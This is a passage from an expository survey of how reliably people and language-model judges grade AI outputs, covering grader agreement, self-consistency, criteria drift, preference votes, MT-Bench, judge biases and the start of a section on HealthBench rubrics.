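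The instructions probably contributed to the disagreement. They defined a fluent sentence as grammatical and coherent, and gave an example with two continuations of a text about a man stopped for speeding. In the one marked as more fluent, he tells officers that he has been a *Star Wars* fan for ten years. In the other, he threatens a motorist who refused to stop at a red light. A reader could reasonably pick either. Dinkar and colleagues then tried a new definition that focused on grammar. Agreement rose in the two worst batches and fell in the two best, just as it had when they only added people, so the new wording may have made no difference.

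### A factuality evaluation rerun in 2025

Graders should agree more easily on whether a statement is true than on whether it is fluent. A 2022 study had three systems define 50 scientific terms, once simply and once technically, producing 300 definitions. Two graders said whether each definition contained a factual error and, if so, rated its severity from 1 to 4. In *ReproHum #0033-05*, Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues (2025) gave the same 300 definitions to two doctoral students in psychology, who could look things up online. Each student received the equivalent of £72, or 24 pence per definition.

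| System | Both graders found an error, 2022 | Both graders found an error, 2025 | At least one did, 2022 | At least one did, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | 16% | 57% | 38% | 78% |
| GeDi | 33% | 51% | 52% | 78% |
| DExperts | 67% | 54% | 86% | 78% |

In 2022 the reranker, which writes 100 candidate definitions and picks one, appeared to make a quarter as many errors as DExperts. In 2025 the three systems did not clearly differ, because gaps of 3 to 6 points are well within chance with 100 definitions per system. The texts were the same in both years, so the ranking had depended on who was grading.

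Florescu and colleagues suggest that the labels for DExperts were the most reproducible, because their CV* was 21, compared with 43 for GeDi and 112 for the reranker. But CV* depends on whether one counts failures or successes. For definitions that at least one grader passed, it is 33 for DExperts and 31 for GeDi, which reverses their order.

Compared with the original study, alpha fell from 0.59 to 0.47 for the yes-or-no question and from 0.55 to 0.13 for severity. The graders' comments suggest that agreement fell because they had trouble with incomplete or slightly imprecise definitions, and because the instructions did not make clear whether an omission counts as an error. The original graders included study authors, who may have shared an understanding of which flaws to accept.

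Subject experts agreed more closely. Two medical students reached an alpha of 0.68 on whether each of the 174 medical definitions contained an error. Two physics experts reached 0.79 on 42 definitions, but one more disagreement would have lowered that to 0.65 or less, because they found errors in nearly all of the definitions and disagreed about only one.

Florescu and colleagues summarize results from two other laboratories that had already rerun the fluency ratings from the same 2022 study. One obtained lower scores overall, but the three systems kept their relative positions. The other found less agreement between graders but similar differences between systems. The ranking was therefore reproduced for fluency, though not for factuality.

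A ranking becomes unreliable when new graders object to something that one system does more than the others. For example, if the reranker's definitions were often incomplete but rarely false, graders who treat omissions as errors would penalize it most. Comparing systems graded by the same people in the same run is therefore safer than comparing scores from separate runs, but the ranking still depends on how those people understood the question.

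Some evaluations give similar results when repeated. In *GENIE Toward Reproducible and Standardized Human Evaluation for Text Generation*, Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers grade a model's answers to 360 science questions on three different weekdays, and the average grades were broadly stable. They also found that grading many answers once each gave steadier averages than grading a third as many answers three times each, which fits the earlier arithmetic on how to spend a fixed budget.

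### Asking the same person twice

New graders may give different results because their standards differ, or because each grader's own grades vary from one day to another. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, separated these causes by giving 16 crowd workers the same questions two weeks apart. The workers labeled existing texts, not language model output, in four tasks of 50 items each. The researchers chose items that earlier annotators had disagreed about.

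| Task | Agreement with another person | Agreement with own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is this post offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is the sentiment positive, negative or neutral? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does this expression refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All | 66.7% | 74.2% |

People changed their answers about a quarter of the time when they repeated the evaluation. Even the most consistent person repeated only 81.5% of their answers, and the least consistent repeated 67.5%, so a few careless workers don't explain the inconsistency.

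Two different people disagreed on 33% of the items, and one person disagreed with their own earlier answer on 26%. These figures would be equal if everyone shared one standard but applied it inconsistently. The gap of about 7 points is therefore a rough measure of lasting differences between people, and more than three-quarters of the disagreement comes from individual inconsistency. That share would probably be different on ordinary items, since these were unusually hard. The 16 people who finished may also have been more careful than the 14 who dropped out.

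Abercrombie and colleagues hoped the two kinds of agreement would also separate items that are matters of opinion from those that are ambiguous or difficult. To test this, two researchers labeled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their labels showed no significant relation to the measured agreement, and the kappa between the two researchers ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task. Grading twice gives an estimate of the noise, but it has not yet proved reliable for identifying which items are matters of opinion.

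Dinkar and colleagues invited 12 of their graders back after about a month to judge the fluency of model outputs again, and seven came. The alpha between their new and earlier choices was 0.46, compared with an average of 0.13 between different graders. This suggests that people had settled on different ideas of "fluent", as one would expect from an unclear definition, though seven people are too few to be sure.

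Studies rarely report self-consistency, which is how often graders give the same answer when they grade an item again. Abercrombie and colleagues found 56 papers that reported it in an archive of more than 80,000, and over half of those concerned machine translation. Fifteen of the 56 don't give enough information to work out how long the graders waited before grading an item again. In most of the others, the graders saw the repeated items in the same session and may have remembered their first answers. Two earlier studies that varied the interval found that self-consistency fell as it grew, so figures from a single session are probably too high.

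### Standards that change during grading

Drift, unlike unsteadiness, does not average out over many items. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) report a form of drift in nine practitioners who build products with language models and were trying out EvalGen, a tool for creating automatic checks on a model's outputs.

EvalGen starts from the prompt the user wants to test. GPT-4 proposes criteria for a good output, such as a length limit or a certain tone, and the user edits the list. An LLM then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as code or as instructions for a model judge. Meanwhile, the user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad. The tool keeps the checks that best match those marks.

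The practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading led them to change those criteria. Some chose to grade a few outputs before writing any criteria, and they still revised their criteria as they read more. They also went back and changed earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before people have judged outputs.

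Grading criteria change because people first write them for the outputs they can imagine. Suppose a shop wants summaries of customer reviews that are short and faithful. After 30 summaries, the grader finds one that repeats a customer's phone number. It meets both criteria but is clearly unacceptable, so the grader adds a rule about private information and has to check the first 30 summaries again. The original criteria can also change, because the grader can't define "short" until they have seen how long the model's summaries tend to be. A new model may then make mistakes that none of the old outputs contained.

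This is a problem for any tool that learns from human grades. If a user changes standards halfway through, EvalGen looks for checks that match a mixture of the old standard and the new one. Telling graders to keep their first criteria would make the grades more consistent but discard what the graders had learned. A study of nine people can show that criteria drift happens, but not how common it is or how much it changes the final scores.

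Graders may also interpret a written definition differently from the start. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 chatbots the same 30 messages, one for each day, from a fictional user who gradually becomes psychotic. One chatbot ended the conversation on the last day, which left 449 "model-days" to grade. Four trained psychology students rated all of them. One of the ratings, from 1 to 4, was for how clearly each reply treated the user's state as a clinical problem.

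One student gave an average of 2.47 on that scale, while the other three averaged between 2.09 and 2.21. This difference had little effect on the results, because every student rated every reply and Sterna and colleagues used the median. If each student had graded a different group of chatbots, one group would have scored about a third of a point higher just because of its grader.

The students agreed little on a second measure, which required them to flag replies that told the user both to stop talking to the chatbot and to seek professional help. One flagged 6% of replies and another 38%, and alpha was 0.17. Some had evidently counted any advice to see a professional. Sterna and colleagues call this "construct drift", but they show only that four people read one definition differently, not that anyone's reading changed over time.

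They fixed the measure by splitting it into two labels, one for any advice to get professional help and one for explicit advice to use the chatbot less or stop. One person reviewed all the flagged replies, and a second person checked a fifth of them. Kappa was 0.68 for the first label and 0.90 for the second. The second person was stricter in all nine disagreements, so their standards still differed somewhat even with a kappa of 0.90.

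### Guarding against drift

The easiest way to protect against drift in graders' standards is to shuffle the outputs, so that any drift affects all systems equally. The English teachers who compared human stories with GPT-2's in 2021 read all the human ones first, so it is impossible to separate a change in their standards from a difference in quality.

When outputs arrive months apart, shuffling doesn't help, but researchers can mix unmarked **anchor items**, texts with settled grades, into every batch. Khashabi and colleagues made a tenth of their items test questions. Half were correct reference answers, and half were reference answers moved to the wrong question, so that they looked right at a glance. In a translation evaluation, these helped them find and remove five unreliable workers out of 88. In early trials, some workers had begun carefully and later clicked at random, which a single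 test at the start would have missed.

Easy test questions catch careless graders, but careful graders pass them whether they are strict or lenient, so measuring drift requires borderline anchors. If a group's average grade for its anchors falls from 3.4 in the first week to 3.1 in the fourth, a system graded in the fourth week has probably lost about 0.3 points to drift, and the researcher can add them back. A reliable estimate requires a fair number of anchors. If the change in grade varies between anchors with a standard deviation of 0.8, the margin of error is about 0.35 points with 20 anchors and 0.16 with 100.

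**Regrading** is the remedy when the criteria have changed. A team can grade a pilot sample until the criteria stop changing, discard those grades, and then begin the main sample. If a new kind of fault appears later, someone has to check the earlier outputs for it. Reviewing only the flagged outputs, as Sterna and colleagues did, corrects false alarms but cannot find faults that everyone missed.

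In a **recalibration session**, graders rate the same items, compare their grades and agree on rules for the hard cases. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports that kappa among the experts who rated summaries for the SummEval collection rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. Some of any such rise comes from negotiation, as with the linguistics students who revised their summary ratings together. A session can also move the whole group to a new standard, so that the graders agree better with one another but their new grades are no longer comparable with their old ones. Regrading some anchors straight after the session would reveal this, provided that the graders did not discuss those anchors during it.

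### Model judges asked again

Haldar and Hockenmaier tested how consistent model judges are on three tasks by having each of three models grade the same items three times with the same prompt and settings. For MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions for chatbots, the judge picks the better of two conversations or declares a tie. For SummaC, it decides whether a summary is consistent with its source article. For SummEval, it rates summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities.

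| Judge | Self-consistency, MT-Bench (alpha) | Self-consistency, SummaC (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.265 | 0.326 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.507 | 0.628 |
| Qwen 3 (32B) | 0.563 | 0.788 |

Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the MT-Bench comparisons. Its agreement with itself was not much higher than the 0.478 agreement between different people on the same conversations. Those people graded only once, so the closest human figure for self-agreement is the 0.46 from the seven fluency graders, who also chose between two texts or called them equal. However, they had a month between rounds, and the models had no such gap. On SummEval, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 rated coherence and factual accuracy consistently, but all three models were inconsistent on fluency. These models are now well behind the best, and the newest of them was the most consistent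 on MT-Bench and SummaC, so current judges may do better.

The variation arises because the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Researchers can turn this sampling off so that the software always takes the most probable word, and an identical prompt should then produce an identical verdict. Haldar and Hockenmaier turned sampling off on SummaC and compared the verdicts with human labels using balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones.

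| Judge | One run, on average | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

With sampling off, the judges gave the same verdicts on every run and were slightly less accurate, though the drop was no larger than the usual variation between runs. If a judge prefers answer A in 55% of runs with sampling on, the comparison is nearly a toss-up. With sampling off, the judge gives the same answer every time, so the researcher can't see that it was close. A small change to the prompt may still change the verdict, and Shankar and colleagues note that model judges are sensitive to seemingly minor changes in wording.

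Taking the majority of three runs reduces the noise but takes three times the computation, and it can't correct a mistake that the judge usually makes. It raises accuracy to 65% on an item that the judge gets right in 60% of single runs, but lowers it to 35% on an item that the judge gets right in only 40%.

Turning off sampling also doesn't keep a judge the same from one year to the next. Companies update and withdraw their models, and a replacement grades by its own standard. On MT-Bench, the alpha between model judges and people ranged from 0.24 for Llama 3.1 to 0.43 for Qwen 3, so changing the judge can change the grades given to the same outputs. Editing the judge's prompt can also change them.

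Suppose a company's chatbot passes 70% of its tests in January and a new version passes 76% in July, but the company has changed its judge between the two. If the new judge passes 75% of the January answers, the chatbot has improved by one point, not six. Regrading old answers is far cheaper with a model than with people, but the company must have kept the answers. The company could instead keep using the old judge, as some public benchmarks do, but it can guarantee this only if it has its own copy of the model. Keeping the old judge prevents drift but preserves its mistakes. To find out which judge is closer to human standards, the company would have to run both on answers that people have graded.

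## Preference votes on chatbot answers and the first model judges

To test a model judge against people, researchers need outputs that people have graded. These grades are most often preference votes, which compare two chatbot answers to the same request. Developers also train chatbots on such votes, so a bias in how people vote can end up in the models, including those later used as judges.

### Votes as training data

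*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) is an early example. Researchers paid Scale AI, a company that supplies human labels, to compare pairs of texts, and trained a language model to write text the labelers preferred. Agreement was low, and many pairs were so similar that neither text was clearly better. The paper calls it "perilous" to evaluate such a model with the same labelers, because training may have taught the model to exploit their quirks.

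Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the method at OpenAI to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each request, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score, r. The chance that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B depends on the gap between their scores:

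P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the votes as closely as possible. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to write answers with high scores. Labelers preferred the new model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, even when the new model was more than 100 times smaller.

The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had not been screened and supplied no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. The screening therefore did not raise agreement, although it was partly meant to find people who were good at spotting harmful text.

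A reward model is a model judge. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the votes of four-fifths of the labelers, and the models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by the rest. They were nearly as good as another labeler at predicting a labeler's choice.

### MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

Preference votes also became the main measure of finished chatbots, because exam-style tests often missed differences that users noticed. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced two sources of votes and argued that GPT-4 could judge answers in place of the voters.

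MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions in eight categories, such as writing, math and coding. One question asks for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered, ranging from LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, to GPT-4. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes. They earned $20 for voting on both parts of 20 questions, or 50 cents per vote.

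Chatbot Arena is a free website where visitors put their own questions to two unnamed models, vote for the better answer, and then learn the models' names. It collected about 30,000 votes in its first month, and Zheng and colleagues used 3,000 of them. Other researchers soon treated Arena votes as the correct answers when testing new judges, as in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024).

The model judges compared each pair of answers in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. The MT-Bench figures below are for the first part of each question.

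| Graders compared | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties | Comparisons left without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, MT-Bench | 63% | 81% | 66% |
| GPT-4 and a person, MT-Bench | 66% | 85% | 64% |
| GPT-4 and a person, Arena | 64% | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 and a person, Arena | 54% | 83% | 51% |
| Claude v1 and a person, Arena | 53% | 84% | 48% |
| Random choice | 33% | 50% | |

Dropping ties raises every agreement figure, partly because a random guess is then right half the time instead of a third, and partly because it removes the close calls, where graders agree least. Judging by the vote counts, when either GPT-4 or the person called an MT-Bench pair a tie, the other agreed only about a third of the time.

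Leaving out ties can also make a poor judge look better than it is. Claude v1 often changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed, and those cases were counted as ties, so its 84% covers only half of the comparisons. With ties included, it was 11 points behind GPT-4.

Ties also complicate a more recent criticism. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found that 85% raw agreement corresponded to a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but their raw figure excludes ties, while kappa apparently includes them. If both excluded ties and each side won half the time, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, so more than half of the gap seems to come from counting ties in only one of the figures.

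How often a model judge agrees with people depends on the chatbots being compared as well as on the judge. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when two chatbots were close in quality and almost always when they were far apart. A company comparing a chatbot with its slightly improved successor can expect agreement near 70%.

### Why equal agreement looked like enough

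Zheng and colleagues called GPT-4 a promising alternative to human evaluation. Researchers already accept replacing one voter with another, even though two voters agree only 81% of the time. If GPT-4 agrees with voters at least that often, using it in place of a voter should change the results no more than using another person would. The six models' win rates were also much the same whether GPT-4 or people voted.

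The simple error model from earlier makes the case look even stronger. Under its assumptions, 81% agreement implies that each person is wrong about 11% of the time. A judge with error rate g agrees with a person whose error rate is e with probability A, where

2A − 1 = (1 − 2e)(1 − 2g)

Setting A to 85% gives GPT-4 an error rate of just under 6%, about half that of a person. A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other by siding with the majority. If two people vote for the first answer and one votes for the second, only one of the three pairs of voters agrees, but a judge that picks the first answer agrees with two of the three voters.

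GPT-4 still agreed with individual voters less often than a panel's majority vote did. The rates were 85% for GPT-4 and 90% for the majority without ties, and 66% and 81% with them. The majority's figures are somewhat inflated, though, because the majority apparently includes the voter it is compared with.

When a voter disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. Voters called the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. GPT-4 may have caught their mistakes, or it may just have been persuasive. To tell which, the researchers would also have had to show voters explanations for the wrong verdict.

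The error calculation's weak point is its assumption that GPT-4's mistakes are unrelated to people's. If the same misleading answers fool both, they will agree on the wrong winner, and the formula will overestimate GPT-4's accuracy. Replacing many voters with one model also differs from replacing a single voter, because the model's quirks affect every vote, while those of 58 people partly cancel out. Researchers have since proposed formal tests for replacement that require more than equal agreement.

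### The price of a model's vote

The other reason for switching was cost. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) had ChatGPT sort 6,183 tweets and news articles by topic, relevance and political stance. It cost less than $0.003 per label, about a thirtieth of the price on Mechanical Turk. It was also about 25 percentage points more accurate on average than the Mechanical Turk workers, judged against labels from trained political science students.

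They also reported higher agreement for ChatGPT (91% to 97%) than for the students (79%) or the crowd workers (56%). This comparison isn't fair, because the human figures measure agreement between two people, while ChatGPT's measure agreement between two runs of the same model. Sorting tweets with a written codebook is also easier to specify than deciding which of two chatbot answers is better. *GPT Assisted Annotation of Rhetorical and Linguistic Features* (2024) cites later work that found that performance depends heavily on the dataset and the task.

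Grading chatbot answers with a model is now cheap. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) put the cost of comparing two answers, shown to the judge in both orders, at about $0.001 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 for Claude Sonnet 4. The MT-Bench voters cost 50 cents per vote, or 33 to 500 times as much. A test with 4,900 comparisons would cost $2,450 with those voters and about $5 to $74 with these models.

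### Confident answers and unnoticed errors

The case for replacing human graders with models treats people's votes as the standard. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an answer's tone affects how well people notice its mistakes. They gave chatbots hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or with authority, then asked crowd workers to mark errors. The researchers also carefully checked a sample themselves. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each group found an error.

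| Style of answer | Factual error, crowd | Factual error, researchers | Misstates the request, crowd | Misstates the request, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowd found the fewest errors in the confident answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' percentages are consistent with samples of only about 50 to 60 answers per style, so the ranking of the styles by true error rate is uncertain. But the gap between the two groups on confident answers is much too large to be chance.

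Part of the problem was probably a lack of time. Workers were told to look up facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they were paid 60 pence for two answers. At the median hourly rate of just over £13, that works out to less than three minutes to check both answers for seven kinds of error.

Workers also let their general impression of an answer affect their judgment of its facts. In some test items, the researchers swapped in an answer to a different request. The workers marked these answers as less factual, although the swap did not affect whether their facts were true.

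Other workers rated the answers' overall quality from 1 to 5, and these ratings correlated at 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness. The correlation doesn't show that confidence caused the high ratings, because good answers may also sound more confident. But in a related experiment, factual errors lowered the overall score far less than refusals did. A reward model trained on such scores would learn to score a confident answer higher than a correct one. Hosking and colleagues saw a hint of this in Llama 2. Its answers sounded more assertive than other models' answers of equal rated quality, but the models differed in too many other ways to be sure why.

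### What divides voters

In other cases, people disagree because they want different things. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two large collections of votes, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Leaving out mild disagreements, they found that people were divided on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers then looked for the causes in 50 divided pairs from each collection, and a pair could have several causes.

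| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Factual and other errors | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both collections, though with 50 pairs, each percentage could be off by ten points or more. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects personal preference rather than mistakes. This seems to conflict with the earlier retest of 16 crowd workers, in which most disagreement came from people contradicting themselves. Both may be true, because a person with no strong view about length might choose the long answer one day and the short one two weeks later.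 The causes in the table come from reading the answers, not from asking people to vote again.

A model judge's verdicts don't show when people disagree about a pair of answers. On MultiPref, the judge in the study picked a winner in 74% of the pairs that divided people and 73% of the pairs they agreed on. When people were split over whether a chatbot should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge chose the answer that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. When a request was unclear, the judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several readings and 6.9 to answers that asked what the user meant. A developer who trains a chatbot to ask clarifying questions will therefore see its score fall, even if half of its users prefer to be asked.

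### Position bias

A judge has position bias if it favors an answer because of where that answer appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested this in 2023 with pairs of similar answers from the same model. When they swapped the order, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and Claude v1 in only 24%. Most of the changed verdicts favored the answer shown first. The researchers suspected that the bias came from the training data or from the way these models process text from left to right, but they did not settle the question.

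The bias is now small in many of the best models, though not all. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the answer shown first half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a percentage point of that, GPT-5.4 was off by 8 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5 and the small model Qwen 3 8B by 19. The last two gave almost identical verdicts when asked the same question again, so a self-consistency test would not have revealed the bias.

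A model judge's position bias on one task may not hold for another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favored the first-shown answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which had it compare summaries, it chose the second-shown summary in both orders in 273 of the 329 comparisons where order affected its verdict.

The usual fix is to ask the judge twice, with the order swapped, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. This doubles the number of calls. Showing each pair once in random order avoids the extra calls, and the bias cancels out over many comparisons, but individual verdicts remain unreliable. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) investigates whether the model's internal activity during the first call can predict a change of verdict, which would make the second call unnecessary for most pairs.

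### Preference for length and formatting

In an early test of length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list to each, which made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. The bias most likely comes from training on human votes, which tend to favor longer answers.

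Soumik tested newer judges on two kinds of answer pairs. In 50 pairs, one answer was the other expanded to nearly three times its length. In the rest, both answers had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other was in markdown, which adds headings, bold type and bullet points. An unbiased judge would call every pair a tie. Each score below is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other answer.

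| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, including these five. The answers they compared differed in quality as well as length, so Soumik's pairs are the better test of length alone. Judges also differed in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), where three of four favored longer answers. The paper warns that a judge's overall agreement with people can hide such differences.

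Some public tests correct for length with a statistical model that estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. This can overcorrect when a longer answer is better because it is more complete. When Soumik cut answers short, all five judges correctly preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. A simple remedy for formatting bias is to convert both answers to plain text before judging.

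### Preference for a model's own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own answers. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 25% higher, but considered the data too limited to prove a bias. One proposed mechanism is familiarity. A model finds its own writing predictable, or low in perplexity, and *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that judges favor low-perplexity text whoever wrote it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) links the bias to writing style and to data from the later stages of training.

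A judge's bias toward its own answers is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may deserve their high grades. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored its own answers 0.86 points higher than other models' on average, Claude Opus 4.7 scored its own 0.51 points higher, and Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other differences. As a control, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes comparing how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from a model of similar ability, since a weak judge will make mistakes on hard questions regardless of who wrote the answers.

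The usual precaution is to choose a judge from a different company than the chatbot, or to combine several judges in a panel, as in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. That may not remove the bias completely. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favor models that are related to them or behave like them.

Better prompting also helps some judges. Soumik asked judges to score five criteria and reason step by step, and showed them each pair of answers in both orders. With ties included, this raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with MT-Bench voters by 11.5 points to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5 points to 71.0%. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were too small to distinguish from chance.

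### Changing the rating scale

Judges that score answers one at a time avoid position bias, but someone has to choose the scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models rate the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the scales differed only in range. The table shows the intraclass correlation (ICC) between the students' and the models' average ratings.

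| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Toxic language | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Moral choices | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Summaries | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Truthfulness | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| MT-Bench answers | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

Li and colleagues recommend the 0–5 scale, which did best overall, though 0–10 did best on MT-Bench. The kind of item mattered far more than the scale. Each kind had only 25 items, so the differences between scales within one kind could easily be chance. A safer conclusion is that researchers shouldn't compare scores collected on different scales, even after converting them to the same range. When the models rated MT-Bench answers on all three scales, their own converted scores had an average ICC of only 0.74 across scales.

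The figures for MT-Bench were low even though people's and models' averages on the 0–5 scale differed by 8.5% of the range, less than for sentence similarity, where the ICC was 0.91. The ICC can be low despite close scores if most answers deserve similar scores. But the models also agreed less with one another than the students did. The panel figures for MT-Bench on the 0–5 scale imply an ICC of about 0.22 for a single model and 0.43 for a single student.

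### Biases that people and models share

According to Hosking and colleagues, people favor longer answers until they become repetitive. Several of the judges do too. The order of options can also sway people. Li and colleagues cite evidence that model judges put fluent style ahead of factual accuracy, which resembles the crowd workers' preference for confident answers, although it doesn't test confidence directly. Strong preferences for markdown seem to occur mainly in the models. Two people who looked at 30 of Soumik's pairs chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

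A bias that only the model has lowers its agreement with people, so a comparison with human votes can reveal it. A bias they share raises agreement. Suppose a person and a model are each 90% accurate and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 82% of pairs. Now suppose that in a fifth of the pairs the worse answer is longer and more confident, and the person and the model both always choose it. Their agreement rises to 86%, while the accuracy of each falls to 72%.

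Testing judges on questions with known answers avoids this problem. *JudgeBench* (2024) consists of pairs of answers, one of which is objectively correct. GPT-4o scored only 57% on it in 2024 with a widely used judging prompt. Norman and colleagues tested newer models on both JudgeBench and MT-Bench in 2026.

| Judge | Agreement with people on MT-Bench, without ties | Correct on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
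| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 81% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 84% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 67% |

On MT-Bench, these judges perform almost the same as one another and as the 2023 version of GPT-4. But on JudgeBench, the best are right nearly every time, while Llama 3.3 is wrong on a third of the pairs. People vote for answers for many reasons besides correctness, and MT-Bench's answers come from early models whose faults were often obvious, so a judge can agree with the voters without being able to check a difficult answer.

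A model judge may accept a wrong solution even to a problem it can solve. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten math questions, showing it each pair in both orders. It accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of the 20 trials, including some on problems it could solve when asked separately. Failures fell to six when the researchers told it to work out the solution before grading, but it sometimes copied mistakes from the answers it was grading. Failures fell to three when they had it solve each problem without seeing the answers, then gave it that solution as a reference for grading.

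## Physicians grading health answers against written criteria

A vote for one of two chatbot answers combines correctness, length and tone into one judgment. A rubric splits that judgment into many small questions. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, does this on a large scale for health advice. Physicians wrote the criteria, and a model judges whether each answer meets them.

### From criteria to a score

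HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message for the tested model to answer. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a language model generated most of them from lists drawn up by physicians, and 262 physicians from 60 countries then wrote criteria for each one. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, give two examples. An answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. The score for a conversation is

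score = points for all criteria met / sum of all positive points

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese adaptation of the test, describes several of the original criteria for a conversation about leg cramps. The table shows four of them applied to an invented answer.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises seeing a doctor within days if severe cramps persist | +9 | Yes | +9 |
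| Advises immediate care for severe pain or signs of a blood clot | +10 | No | 0 |
| Lists electrolyte imbalance as a possible cause | +5 | Yes | +5 |
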